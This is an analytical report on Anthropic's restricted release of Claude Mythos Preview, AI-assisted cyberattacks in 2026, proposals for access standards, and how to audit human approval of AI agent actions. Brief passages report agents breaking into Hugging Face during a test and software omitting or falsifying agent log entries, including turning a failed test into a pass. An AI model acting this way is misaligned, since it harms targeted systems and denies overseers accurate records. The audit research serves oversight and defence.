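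Anthropic also plans to publish details of flaws sooner. Researchers conventionally wait 90 days after finding a flaw, but EconoTimes' *Anthropic Says It Fixed More Than 18,000 Internal Security Issues* (2026) reports that Anthropic will introduce a 30-day period for high- and critical-severity flaws in January 2027. A shorter deadline may speed up repairs, but it could also help attackers if a project misses it.

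Companies can patch flaws faster when they repair their own code. In the first three weeks after Anthropic released Claude Security, customers used it with Claude Opus 4.7, a publicly available model, to patch more than 2,100 flaws. Anthropic attributes much of the difference in speed to who made the repairs. This suggests that for many flaws, having people ready to fix them may matter more than having the most capable model to find them.

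### How long the head start lasted

Anthropic forecast in June that many other companies would match Mythos within six to twelve months, or between December 2026 and June 2027. OpenAI's GPT-5.5 was already close. AISI, Britain's AI Security Institute, found that Mythos Preview and GPT-5.5, both of which it dates to April, had made some of the largest jumps in cyber ability it had ever observed. Epoch AI's *Are Mythos’ cyber capabilities overhyped?* (2026) notes the sceptics' point that GPT-5.5 was on par with Mythos Preview on a range of cyber benchmarks.

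If L ended when the first rival caught up, it lasted only weeks. But OpenAI controlled access to GPT-5.5 and vetted users who wanted fewer restrictions, so its release did not give attackers the same freedom as defenders. An open-weight model would be a bigger change, because attackers can remove its safeguards.

GLM-5.2, released in June 2026, was the strongest open-weight model AISI had tested for cyber ability. It performed about as well on narrow cyber tasks as Claude Opus 4.6, released in February. By another measure it was closer to Opus 4.5, released the previous November. It was therefore four to seven months behind the Claude models, while Ee and Kraprayoon estimate the usual gap at about eight months. If open-weight developers took four to eight months to match Mythos Preview, they would do so between August and December 2026.

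Open-weight models may need longer to match Mythos Preview because it was an unusually large advance over Opus 4.6, especially at writing exploits. AISI had estimated in February that cyber abilities were doubling every 4.7 months, and The Decoder's *New Claude Mythos becomes the first AI model to clear all cyberattack* reports that Mythos Preview and GPT-5.5 substantially exceeded even that pace. No published test appears to have established a date when an open-weight model matched Mythos Preview. The head start over attackers who depend on open models may therefore have lasted until at least early December, about 240 days after the announcement.

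Some critics think restricting access to Mythos Preview was never worth much. The Decoder's *The myth of Claude Mythos crumbles* describes two studies in which small open models reproduced most of the vulnerability analyses that Anthropic had showcased. Lawfare's *Open-Weight Model Advances Make the Mythos Debate Moot* argues that open models are already extremely useful for organising attacks. Both articles give good reasons to doubt that Anthropic could keep attackers from using AI to find flaws. They offer weaker evidence about Mythos Preview's ability to turn a flaw into a working exploit without human help, which was a large part of Anthropic's case for restricting it.

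The head start could be shortest against well-resourced states. CSIS's *Making AI Work for Cyber Defenders* says most assessments suggest that China either already has comparable abilities or will develop them in slightly less than a year. L could therefore be close to zero for one attacker and more than eight months for another. If L were 240 days instead of 180, the October applicants in the earlier example would be exposed for 32 days instead of 92.

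### Attacks in autumn 2026

Discoveries of flaws had surged by the start of November, but experts had not yet seen a matching rise in attackers exploiting them, according to *UK faces ‘unprecedented rise’ in cyberattacks in coming months, warns cyber chief* (Martin, 2026). Britain's National Cyber Security Centre (NCSC) was warning that such a rise was coming. Three weeks later, the NCSC said it had observed "a marked rise" in AI-assisted attacks since September.

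*UK cyber agency, threat companies tracking rise in AI-assisted hacks* (Johnson, 2026) reports that the attackers used software designed for authorised security testing to guide AI models through attacks. They ran it with cheap open models, or with other models through illegally resold access. The security company CrowdStrike was tracking dozens of groups that increasingly left decisions to AI agents. One attacker gave an agent only rudimentary instructions, and within 90 minutes it had found and exploited a flaw at a healthcare organisation in Argentina.

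The NCSC said that none of the weaknesses were new and that good security practice would prevent nearly everything it had seen. It also said that a typical attacker could already get everything the agents' tools offered (Martin, 2026, *UK cyber agency seeing ‘marked rise’ in AI-driven attacks*). The agents' advantages were speed, persistence and low cost.

Private companies also noticed the change. *Security companies are turning away would-be clients because they lack the capacity* (Kobie, 2026) cites a Reuters survey of 16 security firms, which reported that breaches had risen by 30 to 100 per cent. The survey is too small to give a reliable global figure, and firms may attribute attacks to AI without being certain.

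The rise in attacks does not show whether Project Glasswing failed or succeeded. The attackers the NCSC described did not need a model like Mythos, and a company could have fixed most of the weaknesses without one. Resold access is a possible exception, since some of it may be to models whose developers vet their users. The attacks involved no new kinds of weakness, which could mean that partners repaired the most dangerous flaws in time or that attackers found enough old ones.

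The attacks suggest that restricting the best models leaves much of the threat in place. L is effectively zero for a weakness that attackers can already exploit, and only repairing it faster helps.

### The missing comparison

Ideally, researchers would compare what happened with what would have happened if Anthropic had released Mythos Preview to everyone in April. They can't observe that, but they could compare similar organisations in the April and June groups, which received access eight weeks apart. If the April partners installed repairs earlier and suffered fewer successful attacks, that would be good evidence that the head start helped.

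Anthropic has not published a full list of members or the dates of their repairs, so outsiders cannot make this comparison. Even with the data, they would have to account for how Anthropic chose its partners. The first group included some of the world's richest technology companies, which under any access policy would probably have fixed their software faster than a water company.

Testing Mythos and the best public model on the same code, with the same time and staff, would also help. Mozilla's results come closest to such a test, but they compare different versions of Firefox. If a public model could have found most of the same serious flaws, restricting Mythos withheld less from both attackers and the defenders waiting for access.

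OpenAI instead favoured broader access with graduated safeguards, but a change in the overall number of attacks cannot show which company's policy worked better. Both companies' models were in use over the same months, and attackers could choose among many others.

### Costs to those who waited

Most evidence of harm from delay comes from complaints and examples. In June 2026, Chatham House's *In the face of growing AI cyber threats* described concerns about a global gap between the few governments and organisations with access and the rest of the world. In *Advancing America's Cyber Strategy with Differential Access*, Kraprayoon and Mittelsteadt call the Anthropic and OpenAI programmes important but limited in scope, and want the US government to expand them.

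Ee and Kraprayoon are especially concerned about hospitals, utilities and port authorities, which often run old systems and compete for security staff with richer employers. These organizations need tools suited to their systems and engineers to install them, as well as access to a model. Ee and Kraprayoon propose public funding for the tools and engineers. Restricted access also means that independent researchers cannot easily check what a developer says about a model they cannot use.

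R Street's *AI makes the cybersecurity game faster, not new* argues that limiting access to the leading tools is not the most effective defence, because defenders still have to find and patch their flaws. The repair figures support its emphasis on patching, but they don't show that general release would have been safer, since it would have given attackers the same model while thousands of flaws were still unrepaired.

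No public figures show how many refused or delayed applicants suffered an attack that earlier access would have prevented. The harm from refusal or delay must vary a great deal. Curl seems to have lost little, although its lead developer never got the access he was promised. A company with a large amount of old, rarely checked code could lose much more.

The 92 days of exposure in the earlier example also depend on the organisation doing nothing while it waits. It could instead install its suppliers' patches and search its own code with a public model. It would then be exposed mainly to flaws that public models miss.

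## Restricted release as a general standard

Anthropic chose to restrict Claude Mythos Preview, but no rule requires the next developer of such a model to do the same. A general standard would define when and how every developer should restrict a highly capable model. Whoever wrote it would have to decide which models it covers, who judges them, how developers choose recipients, how a rejected applicant can appeal, and when the restrictions end.

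### Current practice

So far, restrictions have not followed any consistent measure of danger. OpenAI initially restricted GPT-5.6, which was below the company's Critical threshold for cybersecurity. It then made GPT-6 Astra, which was above that threshold, generally available and at first held back only the model's most advanced cyber functions.

| Requirement | Anthropic | OpenAI |
|---|---|---|
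| Models covered | The company's judgement in each case | Published thresholds, plus a government request for GPT-5.6 |
| Judge | The company, joined by the US government for applicants to its least restricted cyber tier | The chief executive, advised by an internal group |
| Choice of recipients | Invitations at first, now published requirements | Published requirements, with hand-picked early testers for some launches |
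| Appeal | Applicants may reapply after seven days | Support staff cannot overrule a refusal |
| End of restrictions | No fixed date or test | No fixed date or test |

Both companies have worked mostly on choosing recipients and least on appeals and end dates, although an end date would be fairly easy to specify. A standard could lift a restriction once independent tests show that an open-weight model is as capable as the restricted one. It could also set a review date, when the developer would have to justify keeping the restriction.

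Deciding which models to cover is harder. According to *Explaining frontier model* (Rijo, 2026), the meaning of "frontier model" changes over time. The computing thresholds in existing laws can miss small specialised models. Tests of dangerous abilities fit the purpose better, but nobody can run them until the model exists. US officials were still working out the definition in July, according to *White House reportedly approaches final framework for reviewing frontier models* (Hess, 2026). They finished the framework in August but have not published it.

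Stan (2026), in *Google, OpenAI, Anthropic plan a Standards Authority for Frontier AI*, reported in September that the three companies were planning their own body to do the judging, modelled on FINRA, the American brokerage industry's self-regulatory body. But US law obliges most brokers to join FINRA, and a federal agency supervises it. Without compulsory membership and federal supervision, an AI authority would depend on its members' voluntary cooperation.

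Two days later, Anthropic, Google, Meta, Nvidia, OpenAI and xAI signed a voluntary commitment with the White House. It focuses on independent audits and internal controls, according to Duball in *White House, major AI developers reach 'morally binding' safety commitments*. Writing for the libertarian Cato Institute, Londono (2026) welcomed it in *The Joint Commitment on Frontier AI Is an Innovative Solution* as a path to self-regulation, but thought it left other questions about governing these models open.

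The government could judge instead. By July it was already dictating which companies got new models, according to Constantin (2026) in *The White House is now deciding who gets access to frontier AI*. But the government has conflicts of interest too. Leicht notes in *Cut Off* that the National Security Agency (NSA) may be relying on unpatched flaws for its own spying. If so, it would want to know which of those flaws a new model can find, and to use them before anyone installs a patch. Under the June executive order, the NSA's director decides which models count as covered.

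### Why developers might want common rules

A developer that restricts a model on its own loses sales to rivals that don't, and attackers can use the rivals' models instead. OpenAI and Anthropic have softened their safety policies partly for this reason. Under a common rule, every participant would bear the cost of restricting models at the same time.

Restricting Mythos has not yet visibly hurt Anthropic's competitive position. OpenAI soon limited its own cyber model, which Leicht took as proof that the first restriction had not been a fluke. But only a few companies had such models in the spring of 2026. Restraint will probably lose Anthropic more sales as more companies sell them, since the customers it turns away will have more places to go.

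Customers would also gain from knowing the rules in advance. After the June suspension, Anthropic called for regulation that applies equally to all frontier developers and gives defenders certainty about their access. Anthropic would benefit from such rules, but a hospital or bank that has built its security work around a model also has good reason to want them. Some shared tools are already appearing. In November, the Frontier Model Forum, an industry group, proposed a common severity rating for jailbreaks (Ferreira, 2026, *New framework grades AI jailbreaks across capability gains*).

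### The comparison with dangerous pathogens

The United States already restricts who may hold dangerous pathogens. Under the Federal Select Agent Program, a laboratory must register before it possesses, uses or transfers any pathogen or toxin on an official list, which includes the Ebola virus and the bacterium that causes anthrax. The government must review the list at least every two years. The FBI checks the people who will have access, and government inspectors visit the laboratory. Registration lasts at most three years, and a rejected laboratory can appeal in writing.

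These rules cover everything that restricted release currently leaves vague. The list defines what they apply to, and a government that doesn't sell the product makes the decisions. An AI standard could easily copy the expiry dates, the appeal and the regular review. Access would also be easier to monitor and withdraw. A registered laboratory keeps the virus in its own freezer, but most AI customers don't hold the model, so the developer can watch their requests and cut them off within minutes.

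Dangerous AI models cannot be listed the way pathogens are, because a laboratory knows whether it has Ebola, but a developer has to measure whether its model is dangerous. The result can change when somebody finds a better way to prompt the model. The pathogen programme also deals with only a few hundred laboratories, while Anthropic estimated that hundreds of thousands of organisations and people would need advanced cyber tools, which is more than officials could inspect.

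The largest difference is that the computing power needed for a given AI ability falls very quickly. In *Nonproliferation is the wrong approach to AI misuse* (2025), the policy researcher Helen Toner distinguished between controlling the frontier, meaning the most advanced models at the time, and controlling a fixed level of ability, such as the ability to help a novice attack the power grid. Governments can watch for frontier models because they always need an enormous computing cluster, but a fixed ability may need such a cluster at first and run on a good gaming computer a couple of years later.

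Toner illustrates this with uranium. If building a bomb took less uranium every year, governments would start by monitoring enrichment plants and eventually have to monitor anyone with a large garden, because ordinary soil contains traces of uranium. Nuclear controls have lasted partly because the technology did not develop that way. Misusing AI requires a fixed level of ability, so she expects permanent controls to become more intrusive and less effective. Her argument does not count against a six-month restriction.

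### A proposal for access tiers

Toh and Jain (2026), in *A Multi-Tiered AI Accessibility Model (MAIAM)*, set out a more permanent scheme. They want regulators or an independent body, not developers, to place every AI system in one of three tiers:

- **Tier 1, learning:** systems of deliberately limited ability for students and the public. Anyone may use them anonymously, and developers may publish the weights.
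- **Tier 2, exploration:** more capable systems for research and business. Users register, prove their identity and accept monitoring as capability rises.
- **Tier 3, frontier:** the most capable systems, for vetted organisations and purposes only. Developers keep the weights private, log all use and can withdraw access.

A regulator would rate each system from 1 to 3 on capability, autonomy, the consequences of failure in its field, and a combined measure of intended use and demonstrated safety. The highest rating decides the tier:

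T = max(T_C, T_A, T_D, T_S)

Suppose a small model for designing DNA sequences rates 2 for capability, 1 for autonomy, 3 for consequences and 2 for use and safety. It would go into Tier 3. Rating models this way is a clear improvement on compute thresholds, which would probably miss such a small model.

The same rule could cover many ordinary products. Toh and Jain describe five levels of autonomy, from a system that only answers prompts (level 0) to one that can acquire resources or change its own deployment (level 4). A level 3 system works for long periods with authority to take outside actions. That rating pushes a system towards Tier 3 whatever its other ratings, and a system offered for autonomous operation belongs in Tier 3 automatically. Read literally, the rule would cover coding agents that companies already sell to the public. A regulator would have to relax it or take popular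 products off the market.

The proposal also sets a limit on access. X is how widely people can get a system, from 0 (nobody) to 1 (anybody can download it anonymously), and it may not exceed B:

X ≤ B(C, A, D, S)

Here C is capability, A is autonomy, D is the consequence of failure and S is the use and safety measure. B is, in effect, the widest access that keeps expected harm within the regulator's tolerance. It falls as C, A or D increases, and it rises with demonstrated safety. Above a maximum capability, B is zero and nobody should build the system.

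This states the idea neatly, but nobody knows how to calculate the expected harm. It also treats wider access only as a loss of control. In cybersecurity, wider access lets more defenders repair their software, so a regulator would have to count the harm of making them wait.

Toh and Jain want a body like the Internet Engineering Task Force, which publishes the technical rules of the internet, to handle international coordination. The task force has succeeded largely because companies must follow its protocols for their equipment to connect to everyone else's. A developer that ignored an access tier would face no similar consequence. The proposal also gives rejected users no way to appeal. And because it describes Tier 3 partly as systems at or near the frontier, a model might drop a tier when newer ones overtake it, even if it is just as dangerous as before.

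### Developers who stay outside

A standard cannot restrict a model whose developer refuses to follow it. If that developer publishes the weights, others can remove the safeguards for very little money. Toh and Jain cite researchers who removed them from a 70-billion-parameter Llama model for less than $200 of computing. They accept that some developers will publish regardless, and claim only that tiers would make this rarer and more expensive.

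Suppose ten developers can each build a model as dangerous as Mythos, and each independently has a 10 per cent chance of publishing its weights within six months. The chance that at least one does so is 65 per cent. If eight of them join a restricted-release standard and keep their weights private, that chance falls to 19 per cent.

The developers most likely to publish are also the least likely to join. If the two developers who stay out each have a 50 per cent chance of publishing, the standard reduces the chance that at least one developer publishes only from 89 to 75 per cent. That may still be worthwhile because it gives defenders more time on average, but most of the benefit depends on recruiting those two.

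Some of them may be persuadable. Meta and Nvidia, which have both favoured open weights, signed the White House commitment in September, though promising audits is much easier than promising not to publish models. Chinese developers would need a different approach. Brookings' *AI risks from non-state actors* collects essays by American and Chinese experts on whether their governments could cooperate against misuse by terrorists and criminals. Both governments have reason to fear such groups, so they are more likely to cooperate on this than on limiting each other's military. But Chinese companies gain influence abroad by giving models away, and would want something in return for stopping.

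### Power and incumbents

The Stimson Center's *We Can't Let the Mythos Moment Consolidate AI Power* (2026) warns that restrictions concentrate control over AI in a few companies and government agencies. Konwinski's *Concentration of power in AI is a risk, not a solution* (2026) complains that universities whose research made modern AI possible essentially cannot use the most advanced systems. This is overstated, since universities can buy the public versions, but their researchers may well have trouble getting the restricted ones.

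Developers can also use safety restrictions against competitors. *Open platforms beat power plays* accepts Fable 5's limits on hacking and bioweapons but objects that Anthropic also restricted its use for building rival language models. At launch, Anthropic did not tell users when it sent a request that looked like distillation to a weaker model, a practice that had at least as much to do with its business as with public safety. Anthropic apologised and made the switches visible within two days, according to the Stimson Center.

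A common standard could forbid commercial restrictions presented as safety measures and let an independent body choose recipients. But it could also favor the companies that helped write it, because established companies can afford the lawyers and security staff that compliance requires. Stan reported that the White House largely left smaller and open-source developers out of its previews of the August framework. A standards authority run by Google, OpenAI and Anthropic would also raise suspicions of favoring established companies unless outsiders had real voting power.

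Publishing weights would not spread power evenly either. Tshilidzi Marwala, rector of the United Nations University, notes in a foreword to Stinckwich, Wong and colleagues' *AI Systems as Digital Public Goods* (2026) that people without the data, computers and expertise to run an open model may still be unable to use it. They could pay a local company to run it for them, but if the developer of a closed model refuses them access, they cannot get it from anyone else.

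Leicht suggests that countries outside the United States could offer American companies cheap electricity for data centres in return for a contractual guarantee of access to the best models. A company that broke the contract would lose the power supply to its expensive data centre. This might work for a country with spare electricity, but it offers little to a poor one, and the company would still have to obey an American export order.

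### Secret criteria

An applicant cannot contest a refusal without knowing the reason for it, and outsiders cannot tell whether a developer treats strangers the same as its own investors. The Federation of American Scientists' *Towards Evidence-Based Frontier AI Safety* (2026) calls for verifiable evidence about high-stakes AI instead of faith in institutions, and it is reasonable to ask for the same kind of evidence about access decisions.

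Developers have good reason to keep their fraud signals and full member lists secret, but they could publish their general criteria, how many people applied, how many they refused and how long applicants waited. An auditor could also examine a random sample of decisions in confidence and report how many broke the developer's own rules.

### Danger as marketing

OpenAI's chief executive, Sam Altman, accused Anthropic of using "fear-based marketing" to promote Mythos, according to Neowin's *Sam Altman says Anthropic's using fear-based marketing to promote Mythos*. He compared it to building a bomb and then offering to sell a shelter for $100 million, but only to customers the seller picks. He also conceded that there would be legitimate safety concerns.

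Altman had a competitive motive for saying this, and OpenAI restricted its own cyber models and later rated Astra Critical. His $100 million price was also a little unfair, since that was the value of the usage credits Anthropic was giving its partners. However, he was right about the incentive, and a company may also limit sales because it lacks the computing power to serve many customers. Leicht reports that Anthropic was so short of computing power that it was seeking space in a data centre belonging to its rival xAI.

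A standard could deal with this by requiring a developer to show an independent tester that its model crosses a published threshold before restricting it on safety grounds. Being short of chips or wanting publicity would not be enough. Mythos Preview would probably have crossed such a threshold, given what Britain's AI Security Institute (AISI) found in April. The same test would also expose a company that played down its model's abilities to sell it to everyone.

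### Models that misbehave on their own

Vetting a model's users does not make the model trustworthy. OpenAI's agents broke into Hugging Face during an internal test, before any question of customers arose. AISI's *Towards technical best practice for frontier AI development* (2026) warns that risks are now emerging earlier, during development. AISI wants to help companies agree on good practice during development and is not asking for mandatory rules.

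Restricted release helps a little. With fewer copies in use, the developer has fewer actions to monitor, and a skilled partner may be more likely than an ordinary customer to notice something odd and report it. But trusted partners also tend to run the least restricted versions on the most important systems, where a misbehaving model could do more damage. OpenAI responded better to GPT-6.1 Astra's alignment problems by shelving the model than it would have by giving it to a select group. A standard for access would therefore also need rules on testing, containment and monitoring before anyone outside the company uses a model.

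### Biology and persuasion

A head start is useful in cybersecurity because defenders can repair the flaws that a model finds, but nobody can fix weaknesses in the human immune system within weeks. Leicht guesses that defenders might need a few more weeks for biological risks than for cyber ones, which seems optimistic for anything that requires a new vaccine. If a countermeasure takes five years (P = 1,825) and attackers catch up after 240 days, the earlier formula gives 1,585 days of exposure even for an organisation with access from the first day.

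A biological restriction would therefore have to last much longer, but it would also inconvenience fewer people. Most businesses run software that needs repair, while relatively few need help engineering viruses. Biology also has physical checkpoints that don't depend on the model, because an attacker with complete instructions still has to obtain the materials. *Deterrence by Resilience* (Sherwood-Randall, McQuade and colleagues, 2026) lists the screening of DNA orders and the regulation of laboratories among the ways to prevent an attack, alongside controls on AI models and biological data.

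Persuasion is the field least suited to restricted release. It has no equivalent of a penetration tester's certificate, and honest and dishonest campaigns make much the same requests for messages that will change voters' minds. Verifying the customer's identity would not help much either, because a well-known political party could misuse the model. A standard would do better to leave persuasion out and cover only fields where developers can identify legitimate users and those users can make use of extra time.

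### Resilience as the alternative

In *The missing quadrant in responses to AI*, Kapoor, Bommasani and Narayanan (2026) expect highly capable models to remain widely available. They consider AI transformative, but think the speed of human and organisational change will limit its effects more than the technology will. They therefore favour many kinds of defence and call resilience, society's ability to withstand and recover from harm, the most neglected. They accept that slowing change can provide valuable time, but object to preserving existing arrangements for their own sake.

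Toner is more specific about how to use the time. In cybersecurity, governments could train the operators of critical infrastructure, get new defensive tools into widely used software, and plan for recovery after a major attack. In biology, they could screen DNA orders, stockpile protective equipment, and develop drugs that work against many viruses at once. She would lengthen the adaptation buffer by temporarily delaying the spread of dangerous abilities and by forecasting them earlier, so that this work can begin before the first dangerous model exists.

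This approach works against every attacker, including one with a stolen or foreign model. The repair figures from Project Glasswing also support it, because maintainers fell behind on fixing flaws, not on finding them. Funding is a harder problem. The Stimson Center fears that restrictions will divert money and attention from defence, and notes that the Trump administration proposed cutting $700 million from the federal cybersecurity agency's 2027 budget. However, Woollaston (2026) reports in *AI resilience is the latest buzzword, but what does it actually mean?* that the OpenAI Foundation has committed $25 billion to what it calls societal resilience. Neither figure shows that restricted release takes money from defence, because a developer can vet its customers without affecting a government's budget.

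The two camps disagree less about Mythos than their titles suggest. The Stimson Center concedes that a temporary restriction may have been right for the first model of its kind, and Toner supports keeping new abilities private for a while. Both object mainly to permanent tiers, and restrictions that expired on a set date and came with funding for repairs would address much of their criticism. Toh and Jain, by contrast, would permanently limit the most capable systems to vetted users.

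Resilience could still fail if AI advances too fast. Toner admits that she would not like society's chances if several new threats arrived within a few years, and that adaptation may not work against AI systems that escape human control. If threats did arrive that quickly, hospitals and water companies would need more time than any voluntary restriction has so far given them.

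## Records of human approval for AI-driven actions

Vetting a customer does not show that anyone approved what the customer's agent later did. For example, in-house teams in Anthropic's Red Team tier promise to get each test approved in advance. If a test later damaged a server, the team might have to prove that it had obtained that approval.

Surapani, Kakitapelli and colleagues (2026), in *Authorization Architectures for Tool-Using AI Agents*, reviewed 89 sources on how agents get permission to act. They argue that every consequential action should be traceable to a person, stay within what that person delegated and remain open to challenge afterwards. They found few documented deployments that reliably meet all three requirements.

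### What a claim has to specify

Companies tend to describe their approval process in a single sentence, such as "a person approves every external email". Zhao (2026), in *Auditable Claims about AI Agents*, argues that nobody can check such a claim until the company has specified four things:

- the policy the agent is supposed to follow, including its version
- the actions and the period that the claim covers
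- the records that would settle the claim, who writes each one, and whether an auditor can get them
- the rule for reaching a verdict from those records

Zhao borrowed the approach from auditing. Before accepting an assurance job, an accountant must check whether suitable criteria exist and whether the evidence will be available. A claim such as "our agent is safe" fails this check before anyone examines the logs.

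The auditor can then reach one of three verdicts. The claim is supported if the records cover every action in scope and show that each one followed the policy. It is contradicted if the records show that any action broke the policy. In every other case the claim is undecidable, and the auditor has to say which record is missing.

Before using a missing approval to contradict a claim, an auditor must know that the log of approvals is complete for the period in question. Otherwise, somebody may have approved the action and the firm may have lost the entry.

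### A month of emails

Zhao illustrates the method with a firm whose agent reads a folder of documents, summarises them and emails them to people. Zhao constructed the records for teaching and did not run an agent.

In this example, a confirmation is a click or message of assent that the agent's own interface records. A grant is a permission issued and recorded by an authorization server, a separate system that the agent does not control. The firm's policy, P-7, accepts only grants. Before the agent sends any email with an attachment outside the firm, a signed-in person must approve a grant that specifies the recipient and the attachment's hash, a short fingerprint that changes if the file changes. One grant can list several documents for the same recipient, so a person can approve them together.

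The auditable version of the firm's claim is that every email with an attachment that its agent sent to outsiders in March 2026 complied with version 3 of P-7. The auditor gets three logs, one each from the agent, the authorization server, and the mail gateway, which every external email has to pass through. The auditable claim is narrower than the firm's original sentence because it leaves out emails without attachments. A customer who had heard only the original could be misled even if an auditor supported the narrower version.

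The auditor first looks at the agent's settings. They include an approval step but also let the agent email any address, although its task involves only one outside lawyer. The settings determine only what the agent could do in March, so the auditor can't judge the claim until seeing what the agent sent.

According to the authorization server, the user Alvarez approved grant g-5531 at 10:02:11 on 4 March. The agent logged email tx-19 under that grant three seconds later, and the gateway logged its delivery one second after that. The recipient and hash match in all three logs, so the email complied with the policy.

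Two days later, the agent sent email tx-23 to a press address, and the gateway's log confirms the delivery. The agent's log contains a confirmation by Alvarez in the chat window, but neither that log nor the authorization server's log, which is complete for the period, contains a grant for the email. This one email is enough to contradict the claim about March as a whole.

Alvarez may have read the message carefully and wanted to send it, which would be approval in the everyday sense. But the only evidence of this comes from the software under audit. If a firm wrote a policy that accepts confirmations, tx-23 would comply with it. Anyone checking would still have to trust the agent's interface to report clicks accurately.

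For tx-31, the agent's log has neither a grant nor the tracking number that would link the email to the other records. The firm also lost the authorization server's log for that hour while moving its storage. Somebody may have approved the email, so the auditor cannot call it a violation, and the finding is undecidable. Zhao would report the lost log separately, as a failure of record-keeping.

The last problem is an email missing from the agent's log. The log passes every technical check because its signatures are valid and each entry includes a hash of the one before. But it lists three external emails with attachments, while the gateway lists four from the agent's account. The authorization server has no grant for the extra one. The agent may have sent it by a route that bypasses its log, the log may have dropped the entry, or an employee may have used the same account. This email also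 stays undecidable until another record identifies the sender, such as a gateway record of which program connected to it.

Even if the firm had explained tx-23, its claim would have failed because two other emails were unresolved. It could do better next month by adding a tracking number to every email and having the gateway record which program sent it. The gateway could also check for a grant before delivering anything, a check that would have stopped tx-23 from leaving the firm.

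### Three conditions for supporting a claim

Zhao proves that an auditor must meet three conditions to support claims like this one. The proofs all rely on a case where two different histories of March would leave exactly the same records, but the claim is true in one history and false in the other. An auditor who has only those records cannot tell which history happened, so the only safe verdict is "undecidable". Zhao assumes that the agent and the team running it may leave actions out of their own records, while writers outside their control accurately record whatever passes through them.

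An auditor first needs an independent record of every action. Suppose the agent sends emails a and b with grants, and also sends email c without one and leaves it out of its log. That log would be the same if the agent had sent only a and b, so it cannot support the claim that every email had a grant. The gateway's log would include c. If the gateway's log identifies the agent as the sender and a complete log of grants has no entry for c, the two logs contradict the claim. The gateway records only actions that pass through it, so an agent that can upload the file to a website could bypass it.

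The approval must also match the action's exact details. If the authorization server records that Alvarez approved an email to the lawyer but not which file to attach, the records would look the same whether the agent attached the file Alvarez had in mind or a different one. The grant for an email therefore needs the recipient and the attachment, and the grant for a payment would need at least the amount and the account. *Autonomous Action Runtime Management (AARM)* (Errico, 2026) cites research in which attackers forged approval prompts or made the prompt differ from the action that followed.

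The remaining condition is that the auditor must check a log's completeness separately from its integrity, meaning that nobody has altered it. Companies often offer signatures and hash chains as proof of a reliable log, but these protect only the entries that exist. Let H be the function that produces a hash. The log stores

h₁ = H(a) and h₂ = H(b, h₁)

alongside the entries for emails a and b. If somebody later edits the entry for a, the stored h₁ no longer matches it, and the auditor can see that the log has changed. But if the agent sends c and never writes an entry for it, the log contains a, b, h₁ and h₂, exactly as it would if c had never existed. Every hash is correct, and the signature on them is valid.

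The agent's team could also remove an entry later, recalculate the hashes and sign the log again. An outsider with an earlier copy of the latest hash would notice the change, but that copy would not reveal c either. In *Hearsay*, Dai, Yang and colleagues (2026) made an agent's software omit or invent an entry in each of 28 runs. The software's hash chain passed as valid every time, while a log kept outside the software exposed all 28 errors.

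These conditions make a claim much easier to contradict than to support, because a single email can contradict it, while supporting it requires evidence about every email in the month. Even then, the three conditions are necessary but not sufficient, and no log can establish what Alvarez understood when approving a grant.

### Independent records in practice

Most agent software does not keep records that an outsider could check without trusting the software itself. Dai and colleagues examined sixteen frameworks for building and running agents and found none that did. SWE-agent, one of the tools they ran, had gaps in its records even when no one had tampered with them. In 19 of 28 runs with one model, it rejected some of the model's replies and saved neither the replies nor the rejections. The records looked orderly, and the researchers found the gaps only by comparing the records with an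 outside log.

Careful reading is a poor substitute for checking records against an outside log. Twenty people looked for signs of tampering in 115 altered records and the originals. By majority vote, they flagged 37 per cent of the altered records and wrongly flagged 10 per cent of the originals. In a test of 84 runs, with the comparison rules fixed in advance, an automatic comparison with the outside log caught 64 of 66 alterations. Its check for invented or changed entries raised no false alarms.

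The outside log has to record what the agent does as well as what it sends to the model. In another experiment, the researchers had the software change a failed test result to a pass before the result reached either the model or the agent's record. The log of traffic to the model therefore also showed a pass. A separate log of the programs that had run still recorded the failure, which revealed the change in all 11 runs where there was a failure to hide.

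These experiments are strong evidence for keeping a second record, although the tasks lasted at most seven minutes and all involved programming. They are not evidence about human approval, because the researchers ran the three consumer products with every confirmation answered in advance. That setup also shows how easily a "yes" can be given without a person paying attention at that moment.

### What goes into an approval receipt

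An approval receipt is a signed record that ties a person's decision to a particular action. Errico sets out the contents in AARM, an open specification for systems that intercept an agent's actions before they happen. Such a system can allow an action, block it, change it, postpone it or pause it until a person decides. It must write a receipt for every action with these fields:

- Action: the tool, the operation, its parameters and the time
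- Context: the session and the information gathered in it up to the decision
- Identity: the person the agent is acting for, the service account, the agent itself and their permissions
- Decision: the result, the policy that applied and the reason
- Approval, where a person was involved: who decided, what they decided and when
- Deferral, where the system postponed the action: why, and how and when it resolved the matter
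- Outcome: the result, or details of the error
- Signature: a cryptographic signature that others can check offline

The agent has to wait while a request for approval is pending. The system sends the request to approvers chosen in advance, gives them the full context and enforces a time limit. Errico recommends blocking the action if nobody answers in time. If the firm's policy required approval for such emails, tx-23 could have gone out only after somebody approved it through the AARM system.

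Whether the receipt counts as independent depends on where AARM runs. It can run as a gateway between the agent and its tools. If a separate team operates this gateway, the receipts can serve the same purpose as the mail gateway's log, but only for tools connected through AARM. AARM can also run inside the agent's own code, with access to the user's original request and more of the agent's reasoning. But a bug or malicious code could then call a tool without going through AARM, and the team under audit would be writing the receipts.

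Errico's specification treats the AARM system as trustworthy. The system's signature proves that it wrote the receipt, but doesn't prove that the approver agreed. *Agent Flight Recorder* (Bindschaedler, Botha and Siebenbrunner, 2026) recommends that the approval itself carry a signature or token tying the approver's identity to the specific action. Its format also stores the prompt that the approver saw and records the action the model proposed separately from the command that ran. Both features would be useful additions to a policy like P-7. A hash identifies a file exactly, but an approver can't tell from it what the file contains, so an auditor would want to know whether the screen also displayed the document.

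The Flight Recorder adds about 48 microseconds and 512 bytes per event, so overhead is not much of an obstacle. It protects the events that reach it, but its design goals explicitly exclude completeness, so it does not guarantee that every event is recorded.

### Receipts written by the receiving service

An AARM gateway or a flight recorder usually belongs to the organisation that runs the agent. Figuera (2026), in *Notarized Agents*, argues that the service receiving the agent's request should write the receipt, much as a notary records a contract between other people. Figuera's protocol, Sello, works as follows:

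1. The agent presents a signed permission token, which includes a public encryption key belonging to the agent's owner.
2. The service carries out or refuses the request. It then writes a receipt with the type of action, hashes of the input and output, the result and the time.
3. It encrypts the receipt so that only the owner can read it, signs it with its own key and publishes it in a public log that nobody can quietly rewrite.
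4. The owner later searches the log for receipts linked to that token, checks the signatures and decrypts them.

Neither a hijacked agent nor the company operating it can forge these receipts, because neither has the service's key. But the service usually does not know whether a person approved the request. Each receipt is linked to the token, but Sello's standard fields include nothing about approval. An auditor would need the authorization server's log to find out who approved the token and what it covered.

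| | Receipt from the agent's side | Receipt from the receiving service |
|---|---|---|
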